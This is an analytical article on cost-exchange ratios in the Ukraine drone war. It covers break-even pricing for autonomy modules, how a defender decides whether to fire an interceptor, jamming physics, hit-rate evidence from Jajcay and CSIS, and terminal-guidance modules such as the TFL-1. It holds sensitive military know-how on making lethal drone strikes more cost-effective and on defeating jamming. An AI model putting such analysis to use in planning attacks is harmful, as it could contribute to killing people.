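# Cost-exchange ratios in Ukraine's drone war and the battlefield value of AI autonomy

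## How cost-exchange ratios are calculated

A cost-exchange ratio is what one side spends to achieve an effect, divided by what that effect costs the other side. If a defender fires a $1 million missile and destroys a $50,000 drone, the ratio is 20 to 1, with the defender's cost first. Some writers put the attacker's cost first, so readers need to know the order to interpret a ratio. American planners used such ratios in the 1960s to judge defences against nuclear missiles. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, analysts and reporters have used them to judge drones.

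In Ukraine's drone war, the cost-exchange ratio also helps in judging how much it is worth to let a drone do part of its work without a pilot. Software that steers a drone onto its target raises the price of every drone that carries it, so it saves money only if enough additional drones hit. The break-even point can be calculated from three or four numbers, but getting those numbers is much harder than doing the calculation.

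### The drones

Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A few families of drone matter for cost comparisons.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* puts the price at about $400, though that figure covers a family of machines. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described in March 2025 how crews use the FPV drone as a base and add what the mission needs. Explosives make it a one-way weapon, a release mechanism makes it a bomber, and radio equipment makes it a relay for other drones.

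Most FPV drones depend on a radio link, which both armies attack with electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to disrupt an enemy's links and navigation. This includes jamming, which drowns out a signal, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming because its pilot controls it through a thin cable that unspools in flight.

Mid-range strike drones hit targets tens to a few hundred kilometres behind the front. The Shahed-type drone, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran, has a longer range. Yemen's Houthi movement was the first to use it, against Saudi Arabia in 2019, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. A defender can shoot one down with an interceptor drone, which costs a few thousand dollars, or with an interceptor missile such as the Patriot's, which costs several million but can also destroy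 aircraft and ballistic missiles.

### Autonomy, task by task

Autonomy is a machine's performance of a task without human control during that task. "AI drone" tells a reader nothing until someone names the task. Four come up again and again:

- Navigation: the drone finds its way to an area without a pilot's steering, often without satellite signals.
- Target recognition: software picks out objects such as vehicles in the camera's picture and marks them for the operator.
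- Terminal guidance: onboard software steers the drone through the last part of its flight to a target, usually one that a human chose.
- Target selection: the machine itself settles which object to attack.

A drone can have any of these functions without the others, and manufacturers sell them separately. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that gives an FPV drone navigation or target recognition. A cost analysis can therefore assign each function its own price and its own effect on the hit rate.

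US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone with terminal guidance doesn't meet that definition if a human picked the target. The directive dates from 2012, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. Ukraine had no legal definition when CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers for the 2025 study, and the country's military often used "autonomous" for anything unmanned. A more usable term is "task-level autonomy", which a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard used in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

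*Defining Autonomy* says at one point that no one has fielded end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both claims can be true only if they refer to different tasks, which the paper does not specify.

### From missile defence to drones

In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general at the Pentagon, led a study of what it would cost to keep Americans alive through a Soviet nuclear attack. The published version divided American spending by Soviet spending, giving ratios of 0.8 for 70 percent of the population to survive and 1.7 for 90 percent. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America’s Defense* (2008) that these figures used the official exchange rate between the rouble and the dollar, which made Soviet missiles look too expensive. When his team assumed that the Soviets paid about what Americans would, the ratios became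 roughly 2 to 1 and probably 6 to 1, respectively. At 70 percent survival, the change in exchange rate alone made defence more expensive than attack instead of cheaper. Converting a Russian factory's costs into a dollar price for a Shahed-type drone could distort a cost-exchange ratio in the same way.

Kent's team also let the imagined Soviet attack change in response to each American defence, because assuming a fixed attack would have overstated the defences' value. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose a race between its defences and Soviet offensive forces, and should seek a treaty to limit defences.

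The argument returned with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's research programme on defences against ballistic missiles. In Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, Reagan's arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, said any such defence had to work, survive attack and be cost-effective at the margin. The last test required defensive additions to be so cheap that, in Nitze's words, "the other side has no incentive to add additional offensive capability" (quoted in Costlow 2022, *A Curious Criterion*). If ΔA is what the attacker pays for one more weapon and ΔD is what the defender pays to cancel it, the defence passes this test when ΔD is less than ΔA.

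This test compares the cost of the next weapon rather than two price tags, so radars and launchers already bought don't count, but new ones do once the existing ones run short of capacity. The test also considers how the enemy will respond. The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*, the directive that made the test official policy in May 1985, called it "much more than an economic argument" because a defence that costs more than the weapons it stops invites the enemy to build more of them. Soviet diplomats were threatening to do this. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a week after Nitze's speech the deputy secretary of state, Kenneth Dam, noted their argument that the American programme would oblige them to build up their missile force.

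Nitze's motives were partly political. Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010) describes the tests as a way to put deep cuts in nuclear weapons ahead of missile defences that could not pass them. Costlow, a missile-defence analyst, argues that the cost test works as a prediction only if the enemy knows the true ratio, wants to spend more, can afford to, and does not already believe that it can get through. Costlow also objects that nobody applies the test to other weapons, such as aircraft carriers, which cost about $13 billion each and could surely be sunk by something far cheaper. The objection about willingness to spend has less force in Ukraine, where Russia launched more one-way attack drones in the last four months of 2024 than in the previous 23 months. The objection about carriers still holds, and it leads to the defender's calculation below.

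### The attacker's calculation

Let c be the price of one attempt and p the probability that it hits. A hundred attempts cost 100c and produce, on average, 100p hits. Each hit therefore costs

c / p.

This is the cost per hit. The cost-exchange ratio, with the attacker's cost as the numerator, is the cost per hit times the number of hits needed to destroy the target, divided by the target's value.

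Now add a component that costs m and raises the hit probability from p0 to p1. The cost per hit becomes (c + m)/p1. The component pays for itself if

(c + m)/p1 < c/p0,

which rearranges to

m < c(p1/p0 − 1).

The right-hand side is the break-even price, the most the component can cost before it raises the cost per hit.

A hypothetical drone that costs $500 and hits 20 percent of the time costs $2,500 per hit. Adding a $100 component that doubles the hit rate to 40 percent lowers the cost per hit to $600/0.4, or $1,500. The component's break-even price is $500 × (2 − 1) = $500, five times its actual price.

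The drone is rarely the only cost of an attempt. *Defining Autonomy* reports that a single FPV strike takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer, and a commander. If their time costs $200 per attempt, that amount is added to the price of the drone.

| Invented case | Cost of one attempt | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone alone | $500 | 20% | $2,500 |
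| Drone with component | $600 | 40% | $1,500 |
| Drone and crew | $700 | 20% | $3,500 |
| Drone, component and crew | $800 | 40% | $2,000 |

When crew costs are included, the component saves $1,500 per hit instead of $1,000, and its break-even price rises to $700. Counting only hardware costs therefore undervalues anything that reduces the number of attempts needed per hit.

The formula depends on the ratio of the two hit rates, so the difference between them can mislead. On the $500 drone, a component that raises the rate from 10 to 20 percent is worth up to $500, while one that raises it from 70 to 80 percent is worth only about $71. Autonomous terminal guidance can therefore add the most value where hit rates are low. That value is capped because a hit rate cannot exceed 100 percent. At a starting rate of 20 percent, no component for this drone can be worth more than $2,000.

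The break-even price also grows with c. A rise from 20 to 25 percent justifies $125 of electronics on a $500 drone and $12,500 on a $50,000 one, so designers of more expensive drones can afford much better computers for the same gain.

The formula counts the full cost c for every attempt, which suits one-way drones. If some drones return after a failed sortie, c should be the average loss per attempt. The hit rate p depends on the combination of drone, crew, type of target and jamming in a given week, so a rate measured in one sector in spring may be useless in another by autumn.

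CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* (February 2025) uses the same formula, dividing the $35,000 cost of a Shahed-type drone by a hit rate of about 10 percent to get roughly $350,000 per target struck. It does not calculate a cost-exchange ratio because Ukraine fights these drones with everything from heavy machine guns to guided missiles, and the researchers' data was too coarse.

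### The defender's calculation

A defender spends an average of d/k per kill, where d is the price of an interceptor and k is its chance of a kill. A $1 million missile that succeeds nine times in ten costs about $1.1 million per kill. Against a $50,000 drone, the ratio of the defender's spending to the drone's price is about 22 to 1, which looks ruinous for the defender.

Whether to fire is a separate matter. A commander who holds fire accepts the damage the drone would be expected to do, which is the chance that it hits multiplied by the loss if it does. Call that expected damage L. Firing removes it with probability k, so firing is rational when

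d < k × L.

This rule does not use the drone's price, so it can give different answers for two shots with the same cost-exchange ratio of 22 to 1. Suppose the drone is heading for a power transformer whose loss would cost $20 million, and has a 30 percent chance of hitting it if nobody fires. L is $6 million and k × L is $5.4 million, so the missile is well worth firing. If the same drone is heading for a warehouse worth $1 million, k × L is $270,000 and the commander should hold the missile back.

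Much of the value of a cheap interceptor depends on warning time. Suppose the commander also has an interceptor drone that costs $5,000 and succeeds half the time. If there is time for only one shot at the drone approaching the transformer, the missile is still the better choice, because it saves $4.4 million on average after its own price, against about $3 million for the interceptor drone. If there is time for two shots, the commander should send the interceptor drone first and fire the missile only if the interceptor misses. This raises the chance of a kill to 95 percent and the average saving to about $5.2 million.

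Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer, argues in the Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents. He also accepts that using a Patriot missile on a $500 drone is unsustainable. The two positions are consistent because a $500 drone can seldom do millions of dollars of damage.

The attacker's and defender's calculations are easy to mix up. The CSIS study of Russia's strikes put the loss from firing a million-dollar air defence missile at a one-way attack drone at over $600,000, which matches the missile's price minus Russia's $350,000 cost per target struck. But one missile destroys at most one drone, which the same study estimates cost Russia $35,000, so the gap in prices is nearer $965,000. Whether the shot made sense depends on the drone's target.

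### What the ratio leaves out

A weapon's price is a poor guide to how scarce it is. Angelica Evans of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, told the Kyiv Independent in May 2025 that comparing launches with production would be more useful than estimating the cost of a raid. The Kyiv Independent's *How much does a Russian drone attack on Ukraine cost?* (2025) puts Russian output at roughly 100 Shahed-type drones a day. A few months earlier, CSIS had put American output of the Patriot's PAC-3 missile at 48 a month, about as many as the number of drones Russia makes in half a day. A side can have a favourable cost-exchange ratio on average and still run out of weapons. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* (May 2025) found that Ukraine had kept a favourable ratio while using up expensive interceptors from its Western suppliers.

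The firing rule can account for this if d stands for the value of keeping the missile. Suppose the defender has ten missiles left and expects a ballistic missile attack next week, when each of the ten would save $8 million. Firing one now to protect the transformer, for a gain of $5.4 million, would then be a mistake, whatever the missile's purchase price.

Whether a defender can sustain a given ratio also depends on the two sides' budgets. If each dollar the attacker spends forces the defender to spend three, the defender can continue indefinitely with five times the attacker's budget but not with an equal one.

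Unit prices also leave out the radar, launcher and on-duty crew that an interceptor missile needs to work. During the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian forces targeted the radars of the American THAAD missile-defence system, the subject of Breaking Defense's *Iran’s targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a ‘big freaking deal’* (2026). Comparing the price of a missile with that of a drone omits the loss of a radar, though that loss can disable every missile that depends on it. Ships are also limited to the weapons they loaded in port. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* (February 2024) explains that captains load for the worst threat they may meet, so they may have only expensive missiles when a cheap drone arrives.

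The number of kills can be the wrong measure of success. Costlow cites an example from the economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean about how the Allies might have compared ways of sinking enemy ships in the Second World War. The aim was to stop the ships from doing their job, and minefields could do that more cheaply without sinking many. Jamming can similarly stop drones in Ukraine without shooting them down. A jammed drone that crashes in a field has failed as completely as one destroyed by a missile, but cost-per-kill figures may leave it out.

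Decoys change the calculation for both attacker and defender. In 1991 Kent calculated their effect on a notional Soviet defence of 200 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of a kill, facing 1,000 American warheads. Without decoys, the defence would destroy 140 warheads and save 14 percent of what the attack threatened. Kent then replaced 20 warheads with 400 light decoys that the defence could not distinguish from warheads. The defence still destroyed 140 objects, but many were balloon decoys, and the saving fell to 11 percent. With 800 decoys it fell to just under 9 percent.

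In the firing rule, L is the average over everything that looks the same on the screen, so if half the drones in a raid are decoys, L halves. For a target worth $6 million, with the missile and odds used above, a shot that was worth the cost of the missile no longer is.

If an attacker launches 100 drones at $35,000 each and scores 10 hits, each hit costs $350,000. If 50 of the drones are instead decoys at $3,000 each, a hit costs $190,000. CSIS acknowledged that its data did not separate decoys from real Shaheds, and a Ukrainian air force spokesman has suggested that almost half the drones Russia launches may be decoys.

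### How good the evidence is

Prices are the less reliable input. The Kyiv Independent found figures for a single Shahed ranging from $20,000, for recent Russian production, to between $193,000 and $290,000, in hacked documents about early purchases from Iran. Which figure to use depends on whether the ratio should reflect what Russia once paid or what a replacement costs now. CSIS got its $35,000 figure by taking the midpoint between its lowest estimate and a commonly cited $50,000. Phenomenal World (2026) points out that dozens of articles repeat a range of $20,000 to $50,000, which makes a few early guesses look like a consensus.

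Reported totals are worth checking against unit prices. The Kyiv Independent reported that most estimates would put the cost of a three-night raid of 903 drones and 92 missiles in the high six figures. But if half the drones were Shaheds at $20,000 each, those alone would have cost about $9 million.

The best evidence for hit rates would be a unit's complete log of attempts, including failures. Published evidence falls short of that to varying degrees.

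Official tallies are the best available data on long-range raids. Ukraine's air force reports how many drones Russia launched and how many were destroyed or diverted. The interception rate is the share destroyed or diverted. The series is long and regular, so it is good for tracking trends, but the rates themselves are less reliable because the air force is reporting on its own performance.

Independent analysis mostly reworks these same tallies. The CSIS study did its own calculations, but on a dataset compiled from the air force's social media posts. Such work is useful because it reveals methodological choices that are not visible in a single headline figure. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* calculates hit rates both against all drones launched and against strike drones alone.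 On days with 100 to 200 drones, the first method gives 40 to 50 percent and the second 70 to 80 percent.

Unit reports are the main source for short-range drones, because nobody else sees the failures. They reach the public selectively, often through interviews with people who want more of the equipment they describe. CSIS's 2025 study, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raised success rates from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent, and calls this a three- to fourfold gain. Those ranges allow a gain of 3.5 to 8 times. For a $500 drone, adding autonomy would break even at a price of $1,250 with the smallest gain and $3,500 with the largest.

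Manufacturers' trials deserve less weight because the seller chooses the weather and the target, and tests without jamming. The same study puts the average range of automatic target recognition at 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A trial can show that a device works, and perhaps its best performance.

Strike videos are the least reliable source for hit rates because crews mostly post their successes. If a unit hits 20 times in 100 attempts but posts videos of 18 hits and 8 misses, the hit rate among the posted videos will be 69 percent instead of the actual 20 percent. Videos are still good evidence that a weapon exists, that a unit has used it in combat, and that it struck a particular target.

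## Radio-controlled attack drones under jamming

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives a nearly complete record of one Ukrainian FPV team's sorties. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak army officer, kept the statistics while volunteering with the team for six months in 2024 and 2025, amid some of the heaviest fighting in the Donbas. He counted a sortie as a hit only if the drone reached the intended target, struck it and exploded. By that standard, 43 percent succeeded. Enemy jamming brought down another 31 percent, and the rest failed in ways that seldom appear in strike videos.

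### One sortie from request to explosion

A sortie can fail before take-off. Jajcay's team turned down requests when the weather, a technical problem or known jamming made a hit impossible. FPV drones can't fly in strong wind, rain, snow or fog. Few had night vision, which doubled the price, and winter nights in Ukraine last 14 hours. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in the radio receiver or video transmitter, and crews stripped many of these for parts. A crew with a working drone might wait half an hour for a free frequency, because up to a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies.

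The drone had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation. The pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and on directions from a navigator, who watched video from the drone and from reconnaissance aircraft. In good conditions the team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike. At common distances from the front, the flight alone often takes more than 20 minutes, according to *Ukranian Drones*, a New York Times feature on Ukrainian crews and manufacturers in 2025. Batteries sometimes died on the way. When two drones used the same channel, a crash usually followed. Ukrainian infantry who heard a drone sometimes switched on a portable jammer without checking whose drone it was.

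Pilots also made mistakes, and even experienced ones regularly missed or flew into trees and power lines. FPV drones were originally designed for racing, so they are agile but unstable and cannot really hover or linger over a target. Ukraine's basic course takes about five weeks, but proficiency can take months, and most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job.

The last few hundred metres are the hardest. As the drone descends, hills and buildings come between it and a pilot who may be 10 kilometres away, and the radio link fades. The pilot can climb, point the drone at the target and let momentum carry it in after the link drops, but this seldom works for something as small as a doorway or a basement entrance. The drone must also get past mesh strung between poles and nets or welded cages over vehicles. In about 10 percent of the team's sorties, the drone hit its target but the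 warhead failed to explode.

### How jamming works

An FPV drone needs one radio link to receive the pilot's commands and another to send back video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and it succeeds when the noise is too strong for the receiver to pick out the signal. The pilot loses control of the drone if the command link fails, and can't see where it is going if the video link fails.

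Distance usually determines whether jamming works. In open air a radio signal falls to a quarter of its strength each time the distance doubles. Just after launch the drone is close to its pilot and kilometres from the nearest enemy jammer, so the pilot's signal is much stronger. By the end of the flight the drone is far from its pilot and close to the jammer. If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, and the drone is 5 kilometres from the pilot and 500 metres from the jammer, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger than the pilot's. If the jammer is 100 metres away instead, its signal arrives 2,500 times stronger. Hills and buildings weaken the pilot's signal further near the end of the flight, which adds to the jammer's advantage.

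Jamming is therefore most effective near the target, especially when the jammer is mounted on it. By autumn 2024, jammers that once protected only the most valuable equipment had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor. By the time the drone is close to the target, the pilot has often already seen it, which is why terminal guidance looked like a natural remedy.

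Jammers that stop the enemy's drones also stop friendly ones, because both armies fly cheap drones on the same crowded frequencies. When Ukrainian forces switched on their own jammers, Jajcay's team could not take off, sometimes for several hours. Russian units faced the same dilemma. An average hit rate therefore combines sorties flown with and without enemy jamming. With enemy jammers running, FPV attacks were, in Jajcay's words, "effectively impossible". Excluding the sorties that enemy jamming ended, 62 percent were hits.

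### Loss and hit rates since 2023

The earliest widely repeated figure is an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, mostly to jamming (cited in *The Drone Revolution*, 2026). A hit rate cannot be calculated from it without a count of sorties. The estimate is also hard to apply to FPV drones, because one-way drones are lost whether they hit or miss.

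In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate for most FPV units had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent, and that jamming was the main problem. The official did not say how the units counted hits or what the rate had fallen from. Still, new and ordinary pilots fly through the same jamming, so if ordinary pilots hit three to five times as often, skill matters a great deal. Some misses attributed to jamming may come from new pilots' failure to work around it.

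RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024, depending on the sector and the operator's skill. CSIS gave a lower success rate, 10 to 20 percent, for drones without autonomous navigation. The same study described units sending eight or nine drones at each target. One success in eight or nine attempts is a rate of 11 to 13 percent, which is consistent with the first figure, though both probably come from the same interviews. Euromaidan Press' 2025 summary of a *Forbes* article reported that jamming brought down at least half of FPV drones before they reached the target. If the other half hit as often as Jajcay's unjammed sorties did, the overall rate would be about 31 percent, near the bottom of the Ukrainian official's range.

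The bleakest estimate comes from a Russian front-line counter-drone unit, which told Izvestia that 90 percent of the FPV drones Ukraine launched around Bakhmut (Artemovsk in Russian) did not reach their targets. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*, which relayed the claim, attributed the failures to distance and terrain as well as jamming. Because its job is to stop drones, the unit has an obvious reason to exaggerate the failure rate. It also cannot see every launch, so it has no good way of knowing how many drones Ukraine sent up.

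The table applies the cost-per-hit formula to each rate, using Jajcay's figure of about $500 in materiel per sortie and excluding crew time.

| Source | Who counted | Attempts that hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor, July 2024 | Ukrainian official, most units | 30–50% | $1,000–1,670 |
| The Christian Science Monitor, July 2024 | Same official, new pilots | as low as 10% | up to $5,000 |
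| RUSI, for 2024 | Think tank's estimate | 20–40% | $1,250–2,500 |
| CSIS, March 2025 | Interviews with officials and manufacturers | 10–20% | $2,500–5,000 |
| Jajcay, 2024–25 | One team's own record | 43% | $1,160 |
| EurAsian Times, undated | Russian counter-drone unit | 10% | $5,000 |

Some of the spread comes from what each source counts as an attempt. Jajcay's 43 percent covers only the sorties his team flew. When he included the requests the team turned down, success dropped to between 20 and 30 percent, which means the team refused between 30 and 53 percent of requests. The lower rate better reflects how often commanders get the strikes they ask for, but the higher one belongs in the cost calculation because a refused request doesn't use up a drone.

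I would not treat Jajcay's number as typical of the front. He does not say how many sorties he recorded. If it was 100, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 33 to 53 percent because of chance alone. But his figure is more credible than the others in one respect, because it weakens his own argument. He wants NATO armies to buy mortars instead of FPV drones, yet he reports a hit rate near the top of the published range.

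These rates describe drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target. In a July 2026 reply to Jajcay, Trench Art accepts that Jajcay was right at the time but argues that terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem for units that have it. According to *Ukranian Drones*, however, fully human-controlled drones still far outnumbered semi-autonomous ones at the end of 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds.

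### How many failures come from jamming

Jajcay's percentages make it possible to separate jamming from everything else. The last row is what remains after subtracting the causes that he counted.

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target, warhead failed | about 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | about 3% |
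| Lost to interference from other drones | at least 3% |
| Everything else | about 10% |

Enemy jamming caused a little over half of all the failures, and all the kinds of radio trouble that Jajcay counted, including jamming, caused about two-thirds. The remaining failures must include pilot mistakes, dead batteries, links lost behind buildings, and drones caught in nets.

This limits what terminal guidance could have done for Jajcay's team. Of every 100 drones, 53 reached the target and 43 exploded. If software had guided all 31 of the drones lost to enemy jamming to their targets, and their warheads had failed as often as the others did, about 25 more would have exploded, raising the hit rate from 43 to 68 percent. By the break-even formula, that improvement justifies spending up to about $290 extra on a $500 drone. That is far below the $1,250 to $3,500 implied by the CSIS figures, mostly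 because his team started from a higher hit rate.

The $290 could be too high or too low. Software can only steer towards a target the pilot has already picked out, so it can't help a drone that is jammed earlier in the flight. But it could rescue some drones that lose their link behind a building and let crews accept requests they now refuse because of jamming. Jajcay does not say how many refusals were due to jamming.

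The same money could go to cheaper fixes. A warhead that always exploded would have raised the team's hit rate from 43 to 53 percent, which is worth up to about $115 a drone and needs no software. Better quality control would also help. If a quarter of the drones never fly and the $500 figure counts only those that do, the army pays up to $667 for each sortie, less the value of salvaged parts, and up to $1,550 for each hit.

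### Drones against mortars

Jajcay's main complaint is that an FPV sortie costs $500, while a mortar shell or a munition dropped from a reusable drone costs less than $100. A well-trained mortar crew can also hit a target in under five minutes, at night, in bad weather and despite jamming.

Whether an FPV drone is cheaper than a mortar depends on how many shells the mortar needs to do the same damage. At a 43 percent hit rate, an FPV hit costs as much as 12 mortar shells at $100 each, so the mortar is cheaper if it needs fewer than 12. At a 10 percent hit rate, the threshold rises to 50. Jajcay gives no figure for mortar rounds per hit, which depends heavily on the target. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, he concedes that mortars have trouble with moving vehicles and with targets inside bunkers, where he thinks FPV drones can be devastating.

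Most sorties by Jajcay's team struck something that a mortar or a bomber drone had already hit. Fewer than one in ten did a job that only an FPV drone could do, so each of those jobs took more than $5,000 worth of drones. Jajcay attributes this to commanders, who had drones available and were not paying for them. Part of the poor return therefore came from the choice of targets, which better guidance would not fix.

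Even $5,000 per hit is little compared with the value of the best targets. If a $1 million vehicle takes five hits to destroy, the attacker spends $25,000, a cost-exchange ratio (attacker's cost to target's value) of 0.025 to 1. The attacker also comes out ahead against a $20,000 supply truck if one hit destroys it. But spending $5,000 per hit is wasteful against a position that a few shells could clear.

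RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* sides with Jajcay on the larger question, arguing that over-reliance on drones is causing significant problems for Ukraine's forces. Casualty figures seem to conflict with that view. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him*, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy attributed 96 percent of Russian losses in March 2026 to drones, or roughly 34,000 soldiers killed or severely wounded, compared with 1,363 for artillery and everything else. This count comes from one side in the war and covers every type of drone, including those with terminal guidance.

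Drones can cause most of the casualties even with a low hit rate, because Ukraine has so many of them. Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, or about 375,000 a month. If crews flew them all and only one in ten hit, that would still be 37,500 hits a month. Drones' share of casualties therefore doesn't show how much each casualty costs.

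Sending more drones does not help a single crew facing an assault, though, because a pilot flies only one at a time. At 20 minutes a flight, the eight attempts that CSIS describes would take more than two and a half hours, and soldiers crossing open ground will have reached cover long before then.

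## Attack drones that steer themselves to the target

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes the TFL-1, the best-documented terminal guidance module for FPV drones. It consists of a camera and a small computer board that fit where the drone's front camera normally goes. In March 2025, CSIS put its price at $50 to $100. The pilot flies the drone to the target area by radio and picks a target, and the software flies the drone the last few hundred metres.

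According to the same study, a portable jammer that protects a valuable vehicle or position covers a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on from 400 or 500 metres away is therefore already steering itself when it reaches the jammed zone. The software also avoids the signal delay, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. In that time a truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres, so it is no longer where the pilot sees it on the screen.

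### From launch to impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes one of the company's test flights in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot with the call sign Professor flew the drone by hand towards a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car, and when a red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. It carried no explosive, and the company had chosen the place and the target, so the flight shows how the sequence works but gives little evidence of how often it succeeds.

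To lock onto a target, the software stores its image from the camera, finds it again in each new video frame and corrects the drone's course. In the demonstration that The Fourth Law gave CSIS, one algorithm tracked a moving truck while another flew the drone, and a separate neural network (software that learns from examples) kept redrawing the truck's outline as the view changed. The company trains its network on combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* summarises a report from the French newspaper Le Monde that describes three modes, which the pilot sees as colours: green for manual flight, red for software guidance, and blue for a stronger recognition mode meant for armoured vehicles.

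Published lock distances vary. Le Monde reported a lock over the last 400 to 500 metres, and NPR reported 500 metres. In July 2026 DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, described a new drone, the Kolibri 10 Advance. Its pilot can use the TFL-1 to designate a target from up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. That last figure comes from the manufacturers.

Drone manufacturers told CSIS that a rival module, the VGI-9, is among the most widely used. Its pilot locks on in much the same way, and can also switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a patch of jamming on the way to the target area. If the radio link survives after the lock, the pilot can still make small corrections to the aim. Another rival, ZIR, from a company of the same name, can also pick out possible targets by itself. It locks on from about 1 kilometre and can fly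 on without a link for up to 3 kilometres. CSIS puts its accuracy at roughly 90 centimetres against targets moving at up to 64 km/h, but does not describe a test.

A third competitor, NORDA Dynamics, was already supplying Ukrainian forces in late 2024, when GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* described its software. By January 2026 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 of the company's Underdog modules, according to DroneXL (2026), citing a New York Times investigation.

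### What the human still decides

With the TFL-1 or the VGI-9, a person decides where the drone goes, which object it attacks and when. Ukraine's stated policy is that a human must make any decision to strike (Pavlov and Hunder, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Reuters, 2025).

After lock-on, the pilot can watch the approach and perhaps correct the aim as long as the link holds. If it fails, nobody can call off the strike, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres and 36 seconds to cover 1,000. Locking on from further away protects better against jamming, but it also lengthens the time in which no human can intervene if the link fails.

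Target recognition changes the pilot's role earlier in the flight. In an October report for Radio Svoboda, Martyshchenko (2026) quotes a user who praised the software for marking targets from a kilometre away that the pilot may not even see. A pilot who accepts such a mark without being able to check it is relying mostly on the software's judgement. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, told the Washington think tank CEPA that operators have to double-check automatic locks.

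Some drones reportedly go further and select their own targets. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that a Russian Molniya drone chose its own target on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The wreckage contained a powerful commercial processor, but that does not show whether a human had approved the target. Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a reported test in which the machine made the final strike decision, but qualified its account with "if accurate". Neither case resembles ordinary use of the TFL-1. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian report from June 2026, still described drones that pilots fly by hand until the final stretch.

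### How guidance fails

Many sorties end before the pilot sees a target to lock onto. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian developer who had tested the technology for almost two years and called it "raw". He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get quadcopters, the usual form of FPV drone, close enough to a target to use it. In 2024, another manufacturer complained that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard for pilots to keep their link to a drone after launch.

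Recognition range is short partly because the cameras are cheap. At 500 metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view captures a scene a kilometre wide. If it records 640 pixels across, a 5-metre vehicle covers about three of them. At 100 metres the same vehicle covers 16. Enlarging part of the picture on the pilot's screen, as both the TFL-1 and the VGI-9 do, can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. The developer who spoke in May 2025 said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Two months earlier, CSIS had reported that automatic target recognition worked at an average of 1 kilometre in combat. Better cameras and larger targets could explain the difference, but so could CSIS getting much of its information from companies selling the software.

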